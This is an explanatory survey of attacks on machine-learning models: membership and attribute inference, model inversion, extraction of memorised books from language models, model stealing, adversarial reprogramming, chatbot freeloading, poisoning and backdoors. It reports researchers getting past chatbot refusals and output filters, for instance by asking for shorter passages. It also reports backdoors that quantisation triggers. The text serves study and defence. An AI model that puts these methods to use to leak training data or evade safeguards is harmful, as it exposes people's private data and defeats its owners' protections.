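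| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on a balanced set (%) | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| Shadow models, one attack classifier per class | 59.6 | 0.3 |
| Shadow models, confident guesses for unusual images only | 53.5 | 2.2 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 |

A low false-positive rate matters because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might ask about. If π is the share of candidates who are members, the probability that a flagged record really is one is

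π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take an attack with a TPR of 2 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, and 100,000 candidates. If half are members, the attack flags 1,000 of the 50,000 members and 50 of the 50,000 non-members, so a flagged record is a member with a probability of 95 per cent. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 20 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members. The probability falls to about 17 per cent, although the attack is the same.

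Real attackers also can't set the false-positive rate exactly, because they don't know which records the target trained on. Jebreel and Sánchez set LiRA's threshold using only the shadow models, aiming for a rate of 0.001 per cent. On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with precautions against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent. When one candidate in ten was a member, an average of 91 per cent of the flagged images were members. When one in a hundred was, the average fell to 67 per cent and varied widely between targets. When they repeated the training and the attack, LiRA often flagged different images.

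These results weaken an accusation based on one flagged record, but the attack can still do harm because an insurer or a blackmailer might act on evidence that is far from certain.

### Attributes and properties

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to guess the rest. For example, someone who knows a patient's age, weight and recommended drug dose could enter each possible genotype into a dosing model and see which one produces that dose.

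Shokri and colleagues question whether inferring a person's private attributes from a model always means that the training data has leaked. If a gene and a visible trait are correlated across the whole population, a good model will learn the correlation, and an attacker can use it to infer the gene even for people who were never in the dataset. Removing one person's record would not protect that person. Measuring the leak from the training data requires comparing the attack's success on people in the dataset with its success on people outside it.

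Property inference reveals a fact about the training dataset as a whole. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin-mining computers, which revealed whether the machines had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. No individual record leaks, but the machines' owner might still want to hide their patch status from a hacker. An attacker can train shadow models on datasets with and without the property, then train another classifier to tell the two groups of models apart.

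### Model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs what a model has learned about a class. It works much like evasion, but without a limit on how far the input may change. The attacker starts with a blank or random image x and repeatedly alters it to raise the model's score for class c, while a penalty R discourages images that look like noise:

x* = argmax over x of [ log f_c(x) − λR(x) ]

With the model's parameters, the attacker can follow the gradient. Without them, they can estimate it from the scores, as in black-box evasion.

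The privacy risk of model inversion depends on how narrow the class is. If a face-recognition system has one class for each employee, an image that scores highly for "employee 17" may resemble that employee. If the class is "cat", the image will blend features that many cats share. Carlini and colleagues describe model inversion as recovering aggregate details of a class, and Shokri and colleagues stress that it does not produce an actual training record.

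Attackers can get sharper pictures by searching only among the outputs of a separate image generator trained on faces. However, a realistic picture may still be inaccurate. For example, the shape of the jaw may come from what the target model learned about a person, while the eyes come from photographs of other people used to train the generator.

### Recovering text from language models

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights encode a training text, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. Extracting a long, distinctive passage shows that the model memorised it, but failing to extract one is much weaker evidence that it did not, since the attacker may have used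 the wrong prompt.

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. A model that picks its words partly at random may do so on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of an exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p = Π Pr(token t | all earlier tokens)

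Even if every token had a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of generating all 50 (p) would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A model almost never predicts ordinary prose that well unless it has memorised it. One of the Llama 1 models had a p of 35 per cent for a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, so an attacker would need fewer than three attempts on average to extract it.

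This test covered 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights, with a new passage starting every ten characters. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only the opening words.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they follow instructions rather than simply continuing a text, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models complied straight away, and the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two.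 They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs for the first Harry Potter novel gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to bypass safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
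| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The results in the table cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the test could not show whether it had memorised the rest. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and the attack failed on all four models.

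Refusals seem to hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through paid services, and also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained the models to turn plot summaries into prose in an author's style, a task with obvious legitimate uses. After training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, including up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced about 7 per cent of a book on average, and never more than 26 consecutive words.

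Liu and colleagues arrived at the 85 to 90 per cent figure by generating 100 versions of each excerpt and counting every match of at least five words. In the experiments across authors, about three quarters of the matched text came from runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent came from runs of 50 or more. Some books leaked in much larger pieces. For example, runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

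Their other experiments suggest that the text came from the models' original training data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in that data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The Murakami novels could not have taught the models what was in the other books, so the fine-tuning must have made text they had already memorized easier to extract.

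Famous books are easy to extract because many copies circulate and models memorise repeated text more readily. A private email that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted intact, but its exposure could do more harm. An attacker who already has part of the email, such as a name and the start of an address, can use that part as the prompt.

### Does membership inference work on language models?

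A model that can reproduce a book word for word was almost certainly trained on it. Most training documents leave no such obvious evidence in a model's output, and researchers disagree about whether membership inference can detect that they were used.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. It measured each attack's AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and no attack exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. True-positive rates at a low false-positive rate were similarly poor.

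Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data, may do poorly on language models for two reasons. First, the models train on huge datasets and typically process each document about once, so a single document has little effect on the weights. Second, when texts overlap, it is unclear which ones count as being outside the training data. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training set, an average of 32.5 per cent of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data. For code, the figure was 76.9 per cent. Conversely, changing a few words of a training document made the attacks classify it as new, even though the altered version might contain the same private information.

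Earlier studies had reported much better results, often by comparing documents from the training data with ones written after it was collected. An attack can score well on such a test by using dates or topical words. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six datasets built this way. A simple word-counting classifier with no access to the language model found strong differences between the supposed members and non-members in all six. The reported successes therefore did not show that the models had leaked anything.

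But Duan and colleagues tested relatively weak attacks, since training shadow models of a large language model is extremely expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA on them. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repeating training documents made the attack much more effective. When a model of 44 million parameters was trained twice on each of half as many documents, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

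Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it. A model may therefore still reproduce its training data even if membership inference works poorly on it.

These attacks work better on collections of documents than on single ones. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models when it combines evidence from many documents. Suppose that training on a document shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice. Averaged over 1,000 independent documents, the same shift amounts to 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2 standard deviations of the average, which would rarely happen by chance. A newspaper with a large archive could use such a test to find out whether a company had trained on its articles, but someone worried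 about one medical record could not.

Better-controlled tests in 2026 supported the sceptics on single documents. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a model from partway through its training and compares documents it has already seen with ones that came later in the same random order, so attacks cannot rely on differences in date or topic. Current attacks had limited success, with the best result on a model of 70 million parameters and weaker results on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also covers later stages of training, and the best attack had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other type.

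### Copying a model

The parameters of a simple model can leak exactly. Logistic regression multiplies d features by weights w, adds a bias b and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

If the service returns p, the attacker can undo the conversion:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all the weights and the bias. Suppose the earlier spam filter, with weights of 3 for "pills", 1 for "offer" and −2 for "meeting", uses this formula with a bias of 0. An empty message gets a probability of 0.5, which gives b = 0. A message that says only "pills" gets 0.953, which gives a weight of 3. Two more queries give the other two weights.

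The 2018 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* describes similar attacks on the online services BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, which returned precise confidence values along with labels. In these attacks, researchers copied several types of model, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

If the service returns only labels, it labels "pills" as spam and "meeting" as legitimate, which reveals the signs of their weights but not the sizes. The attacker can learn more by combining words. "Pills" with one "meeting" is still spam, but with two it is legitimate, so the weight of "pills" is between one and two times the size of the weight of "meeting". Further queries narrow the range. The attacker can never learn the overall scale, because doubling every weight and the bias leaves all the labels the same, but the attacker doesn't need it to build a copy that gives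 the same labels.

Larger models have too many parameters for this, so attackers usually copy the behaviour instead by training a surrogate model on the target's answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) separates two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy is correct, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target. If a two-class target and its copy are each right 90 per cent of the time but never wrong on the same input, fidelity is only 80 per cent. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, while fidelity matters to an attacker who wants a surrogate for evasion, because the copy must share the target's weaknesses.

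Attackers do not necessarily need the original training data. Oliynyk and colleagues list attacks that use similar data, unrelated data or entirely artificial inputs. An attacker with less suitable data can compensate with more queries, and published attacks have used anywhere from thousands to millions.

Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard engineering technique, called distillation. Developers use it to transfer the abilities of a large model, the teacher, to a smaller and cheaper one, the student. It is an attack when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. To copy a language model, an attacker collects its answers to many prompts and fine-tunes another model on them. The student can be useful without matching the teacher on every task. It may be enough to copy the teacher's ability to write code, which is expensive to develop from scratch.

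Researchers have also recovered an exact part of a commercial language model. The last layer of such a model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for each of many thousands of tokens. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only h independent directions, however varied the prompts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues counted these directions using outputs from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered both matrices, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20. The attack did not reach the earlier layers, which perform most of the computation, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

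Imitation has since become the larger commercial concern. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning. Both companies were describing attacks on their own products, and neither figure measures how much the copies improved. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from a rival's answers rather than its developer's own work.

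### Defences and their costs

The easiest way to protect training data is to reduce overfitting, which developers want to do anyway. In the experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez, LiRA found 10.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent when the CIFAR-10 classifier had ordinary training. The figure fell to 2.7 per cent with more varied alterations of the training images and other standard precautions, and to 0.5 per cent when training started from a network pre-trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose at each step, from 93.6 to 94.1 and then to 97 per cent. However, these measures do not guarantee privacy. A stronger attack might find more members, and a low average can hide a few records that remain exposed.

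Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is also small, adding or removing one person's record hardly changes which model comes out, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. The definition limits every membership attack, including ones nobody has invented yet:

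TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can find at most 0.27 per cent of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula no longer rules out finding all of them. A model can therefore meet the definition of differential privacy with a guarantee that offers little protection.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. If the limit is 1, an unusual record with a gradient of length 40 has no more influence than one with a gradient of length 1. The method slows training and lowers accuracy, which Jebreel and Sánchez say has restricted its use. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases, since a model may need to memorise them to get them right.

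Differential privacy also protects only what its definition counts as one record. If each document is a record and a person's address appears in 100 of them, the combined limit is e^(100ε), which is no protection at ordinary values of ε. The same is true of a novel that appears on many websites. Differential privacy also does not prevent people from inferring things from patterns in the whole population or from copying the model.

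Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents before training a language model made membership inference less successful. A developer can also block outputs that match known training text, but Ahmed and colleagues got past some filters by asking for shorter passages at a time. Output filters do not help once someone has downloaded the weights.

A service can return less information by rounding its probabilities, listing only the most likely classes, or giving just the label. This also takes information away from legitimate users, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis is 51 or 99 per cent likely. Rounding may also give little protection. In the spam-filter example, rounding 0.953 to 0.95 changes the recovered weight of "pills" only from 3 to 2.94. Even with labels alone, an attacker can test whether an input was in the training data by checking how much it must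 change before its label does, because training examples tend to need larger changes.

Query limits work better against model copying, which may take many thousands of queries, than against membership inference. LiRA needs at most 18 queries per record in the tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, and the attacker runs the most computationally intensive part of the attack on their own computers. Limits also inconvenience heavy users, and a determined copier can spread the queries over many accounts.

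It is hard to say how well companies protect their models against copying. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, quotes a survey whose writers knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model extraction. Zhang points out that such defences may still exist, since companies have good reason to keep them secret.

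## Reprogramming a model to do another task

In reprogramming, an attacker makes a model do a different task on its owner's computers, without copying it. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the attack and suggested that an attacker might use the image classifier behind an online photo service to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups.

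### A border that counts squares

The researchers started with six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They knew the networks' parameters but did not change them. The new task was to count white squares in images of 36 by 36 pixels. Each image contained one to ten squares, in any of 16 possible positions.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" put each small image in the centre of a 299-by-299 image and filled the border with a coloured pattern, called the adversarial program, that was the same for every image. It also reassigned the first ten ImageNet classes to the number of squares in the small image, so that "tench" meant one square, "goldfish" meant two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

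Let X be the large image with the small one in its centre and zeros everywhere else. The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W contains one adjustable number for each colour value in the large image. M is a mask with zeros in the centre and ones in the border, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, so the program leaves the small image untouched. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, which the networks accept as input. If y is the correct answer to the new task and h(y) is the ImageNet class that stands for it, the attacker looks for

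W\* = argmin over W of [ average of −log p(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖² ]

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The first term is low when the network outputs "white shark" for images with three squares, "goldfish" for images with two, and so on. The second term, with weight λ, discourages extreme values of W to reduce overfitting. The attacker minimises the sum by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but adjusts only the border's colour values, of which there are about 264,000.

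To count the squares in a new image, the attacker puts the image inside the finished border, runs the network and translates the label into a count. The attacker doesn't know the answer and uses the network to find it, whereas in a targeted evasion attack the attacker chooses the output for each input in advance.

Elsayed and colleagues also trained borders for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

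| Network | Squares (%) | Digits (%) | Digits with scrambled pixels (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Digits, untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
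| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

The reprogrammed models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but an ordinary network trained for the task gets about 95 per cent. Scrambling the pixels of the digits destroyed any resemblance to photographs but made almost no difference to accuracy, so the attack does not depend on the new images looking like the ones the model was trained on.

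Adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, had no effect either. A version of Inception V3 trained this way still classified 97.5 per cent of the digits correctly. This training prepares a network for small changes to familiar images, but a reprogrammer can change the border as much as they like. The attack also worked, with lower accuracy, when the researchers made the program almost invisible or hid both the program and the digit inside an ordinary photograph.

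### Why a border can change the task

An attacker can't reprogram a linear classifier by adding a border around its input. Suppose the output is 2x + 3p, where x is the attacker's data and p is a pixel in the border. Changing p shifts every output by the same amount, but raising x by 1 still adds 2. The attacker can push the classifier towards one answer but can't change how it processes x.

Neural networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative. For example, a network might compute max(0, x + p) + max(0, −x + q), where x is an input between −1 and 1, and p and q are border pixels. Setting p = 0 and q = −1 switches off the second unit, so the output is positive only when x is positive. Setting p = −1 and q = 0 switches off the first unit, so the output is positive only when x is negative. Changing the border pixels therefore reverses the task without changing any weights.

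*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses this idea in a proof about two-layer networks with random weights. The program suppresses only the units that would push the output towards the wrong answer. For a simple two-class task modelled on black-and-white digits, the expected accuracy can get as close to 100 per cent as desired if the network has enough inputs and no more hidden units than inputs.

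The proof seems to conflict with the last column of the table, where five of the six untrained networks did badly. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that the original training matters, but they also suspected that the random weights were poorly scaled. Englert and Lazić tested the second explanation. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which use recorded averages to keep the numbers inside the network in a suitable range. In an untrained network these averages are still at their default values, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 random images through each network, and left the weights random. They also blended each digit with the program instead of putting a border around it. Accuracy on the digits rose to between 88.8 and 91.8 per cent for five networks and 72 per cent for the sixth. Training therefore isn't necessary for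 a task this easy, though the trained networks still did better.

Some kinds of training even seem to make a network harder to reprogram. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) reprogrammed two ImageNet networks to read handwritten Chinese digits with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. When they reprogrammed networks trained on Chinese digits to read MNIST digits, a more closely related task, accuracy was only 19 to 22 per cent. Englert and Lazić proved a similar result for their two-layer networks. Long training on certain easily separated data can leave every program with accuracy close to guessing on some tasks.

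Zheng and colleagues say the failures occur because one border has to work for every image. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to two border pixels is (1, 2) for one image and (1, −2) for another. Lowering the first pixel reduces the loss on both images, but the second pixel would have to change in opposite directions. The average gradient is (1, 0), so only the first pixel is useful. The researchers measure how well the gradients agree by dividing the size of the average gradient by the average size of the separate gradients, where size is the sum of absolute values. In this example, the result is 1/3.

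Across 14 tasks, this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.98 when calculated after optimising the program. When calculated beforehand, it did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and it was highest for two of the tasks on which reprogramming failed. The measure is therefore better at describing successful reprogramming than at predicting it, an objection that Englert and Lazić also raise.

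### Reprogramming through queries

An attacker who knows all of a model's parameters can usually run a copy, so they have little reason to use someone else's. Stealing computing time makes more sense when the model is available only as a service. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) showed that reprogramming can work in this setting. They added small random changes to the border and estimated the gradient from the model's scores, much as in black-box evasion. With q random changes, each training image requires q + 1 queries per step.

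They also assigned several of the model's classes to each new answer and averaged their scores. For example, "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" could stand for autism. To choose the classes, they ran the new images through the model without a program and matched its most frequent labels to the answers they occurred with. Choosing classes this way raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over assigning them at random.

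The researchers tested the method on three medical tasks for which labelled data is scarce. These are the results for ResNet 50, an ImageNet network:

| Task | Reprogrammed through queries (%) | Reprogrammed with full access (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from brain scans | 70.33 | 72.99 | 52.88 |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 79.33 | 80.48 | 76.63 |
| Skin lesions, seven types | 81.71 | 82.05 | 76.90 |

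Reprogramming the model through queries reduced accuracy only slightly. It beat fine-tuning on the autism task, but that is a weak comparison because the fine-tuned network did only slightly better than guessing. A method designed for the task had reached 69.4 per cent, and with 1,034 people in the dataset, reprogramming's lead of one percentage point over it could easily be chance.

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed two commercial services to detect autism. Clarifai's content-moderation model reached 67.3 per cent accuracy after 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04. A traffic-sign model built with Microsoft's Custom Vision reached 67.8 per cent after 10,230 queries, which cost $20.46. Anyone using the finished program would also have to pay for a query for each scan.

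The method has not worked well on newer models. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve GPT-4o's classification of satellite images, which was 59.4 per cent accurate without reprogramming. Tsai's method gave 59.1 per cent at a cost of $72, and a later method gave 60.1 per cent for $101. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o responds too little to the small random changes that these methods use to estimate the gradient. On CLIP, an openly available image model, the same methods improved average accuracy across ten datasets but needed more than 600 million queries.

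Zhang and colleagues propose querying the service only once per training image. They train an extra layer on a local model to imitate the service's answers, then reprogram the local model. With GPT-4o as the service, this took 160 queries, cost about 30 cents and reached 87.2 per cent accuracy. Most of that accuracy may come from the local model. With CLIP as the service, the full method reached 85.7 per cent on the same task, while adapting the local model without any queries reached up to 80.1 per cent. Training the local model to imitate the service is also a small case of model extraction, so the attacker ends up with their own model.

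A service that returns only labels imposes a further limit. A spam filter with two labels can distinguish at most two digits per query, so its accuracy on ten equally common digits can't exceed 20 per cent, however good the program is. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate this kind of error, which remains even with unlimited data, from the error due to having too few examples. To come within ε of the best available program with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have roughly

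n = (a + b + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here a measures how many different patterns of labels the program can draw from the model, and b measures how many ways the attacker can translate them. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples.

### A cheap way to adapt models

Much of the later research treats reprogramming as a tool for people entitled to use the model. Fine-tuning a large network can mean adjusting billions of parameters, whereas the size of a program depends on the input. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming helps when data is scarce, because training fewer parameters takes fewer examples. The model also keeps its original function, so one copy can serve several tasks.

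*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups reprogramming with prompting language models, since both change the input and leave the parameters fixed. On this view, someone who puts three worked examples before a question is doing by hand what Elsayed and colleagues did with gradients. *REFINE* (2025) uses reprogramming to defend against backdoors, and cites a project that adapted models designed for able-bodied people to predict the joint movements of amputees.

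Reprogramming doesn't always help, even with full access to the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on photographs of food from 85.9 to 81.6 per cent.

### What the owner loses

Other users get the same answers as before, because only the attacker's inputs contain the program. The owner pays for the attacker's computing, and heavy use could slow the service for others. Elsayed and colleagues also warn that the owner may end up supporting a task that violates the owner's code of ethics. If a photo service solves CAPTCHAs for a spammer, the people who receive the spam are harmed too.

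Related attacks cause similar harm by other means. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes an attacker who poisons the training data so that the finished model also performs a second task. The model's owner might then be blamed for an illegal service. In *SnatchML* (2024), the attacker uses a deployed model's ordinary outputs for another purpose, such as identifying people from those of an emotion recogniser.

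### Coding with a restaurant's chatbot

Company chatbots offer a simpler way to get free computing. In March 2026, a LinkedIn post appeared to show the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle answering coding questions. CX Foundation (2026) reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. But a Chipotle spokeswoman quoted on longform.social called the post "Photoshopped" and denied the bot could write code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers later connected the bot to a coding tool, and Chipotle changed its service to stop them. These accounts conflict, so the case is weak evidence of what the bot could do.

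There is better evidence that people use other services this way. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding assistant into a general-purpose interface for other software. Developers created 93 per cent of them in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could check, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. About a fifth of the routes to a model could select or rotate accounts, which lets users combine several free allowances. The study does not measure how much computing the projects use.

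Unauthorized use of a general language model resembles reprogramming in that the model stays unchanged, someone uses it against the owner's wishes and the owner pays. But a general language model can already write code, so a plain request may be enough. An ImageNet classifier has no label for "three squares", so the attacker must supply both a program and a new meaning for the existing labels. Many of the projects that Hou and colleagues studied also keep the model's original task and bypass only the rules about who may use it and how much. Their methods are closer to ordinary service abuse, and owners can respond with account checks and usage limits.

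An attacker may be able to take more from an agent, since agents can control resources beyond the model itself. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tests whether outsiders can get agents to spend such resources on an attacker's task. The researchers deployed the agents on the social network Moltbook and in group chats.

### Is reprogramming a practical threat?

Few papers study reprogramming as an attack, and there are good reasons to doubt its practical value. It works best on simple tasks, which a small model on a laptop can also do. Finding a program requires either the model's parameters or many queries, and someone who can afford those queries can usually afford to adapt an open model. The results on GPT-4o suggest the original method is even less useful against current services.

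Defences also look feasible. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) notes that cleaning up inputs disrupts reprogramming, and cropping the edges of each image would remove a program in the border. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) found no earlier defence against black-box reprogramming and tested one that monitors the history of queries, a method taken from work on evasion.

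Reprogramming deserves more serious attention to the extent that tests of a model's original task don't show whether it can be reprogrammed. A classifier can be accurate, resist small changes and leak no data, yet still perform a task its owner never considered. The technique may also help with other attacks. *ReproMIA* (2026) uses it for membership inference. But for stealing computing power, a learned program now has little advantage over a written request to a chatbot. An owner worried about misuse has more reason to restrict what a general model may do, and for whom, than to search images for hidden programs.

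## When each attack acts and when its harm appears

Two stages, training and inference, are too few to show how long an attack takes to do harm. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) follows an AI system from data curation through development and deployment to operation and maintenance, and describes openings for an attacker at each step. A slightly finer division has seven stages. The developer collects data, labels it, trains a model, fine-tunes it for a task and distributes it to the machines that will run it. The model then responds to inputs, and the developer retrains it from time to time on newer data.

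In the table, A marks a stage at which the attacker can act, and H marks the stage at which the harm appears.

| Family | Collection | Labelling | Training | Fine-tuning | Distribution | Inference | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | | | | | | A, H | |
| Poisoning | A | A | A | A | | H | A |
| Backdoors | A | A | A | A | A | A, H | A |
| Privacy attacks | | | | | | A, H | |
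| Reprogramming | | | | | | A, H | |

Poisoning takes only one of the stages marked A. A backdoor takes one of the earlier stages, or retraining, plus a trigger at inference.

Distribution is easy to overlook because the developer has usually finished testing by then. Many developers quantise a model before shipping it, storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which this rounding triggers the hidden behaviour, so the full-precision model passes its tests but the version that customers run misbehaves.

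### How long the harm lasts

An evasion attacker may spend weeks training a surrogate, but the harm occurs only when the target model processes the altered input, and it affects only that input. A spammer, for example, has to alter every message they want to get through. Reprogramming has similar timing. The attacker fits the program to one version of a model, so it may stop working when the owner updates the model.

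A poisoner acts once and can't see the result until training ends, which may be months later, so they must guess which filters and what kind of model the developer will use. Once the model is trained, the harm recurs without further effort from the attacker. It affects anyone whose inputs fall in the affected region until the developer retrains without the poison. Deleting the poison from the dataset doesn't fix models already trained on it.

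A backdoor lets the attacker choose when to attack, for example after a model has passed its tests and many companies depend on it. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. Waiting is risky because later training may weaken the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues also report that most backdoors in federated learning fade unless the malicious devices keep taking part, though an attacker can make one last longer by planting it in the parameters the model uses least.

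If the trigger appears in ordinary requests, like the company name in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker needs no access at inference but can't control when the backdoor activates.

Nobody can undo a privacy leak. If a hospital retrains its model without a patient's record, new attackers learn nothing about that record from the new model, but anyone who has already inferred the diagnosis still knows it. Downloaded copies of the old model also keep leaking. The harm may come years after the query, for instance when the patient applies for insurance. A stolen model is equally hard to take back. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

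### Systems that learn from their users

When a deployed model keeps learning from its inputs, a user can poison it without access to the developer's original dataset. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In a third case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

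In these systems, the gap between act and harm is at most the time between updates. Tay had almost no gap. If a spam filter retrains every Sunday, the developer has six days to find a poisoned message that arrives on Monday before it affects the filter. Less frequent retraining gives more time for checks but leaves an older filter to deal with new kinds of spam.

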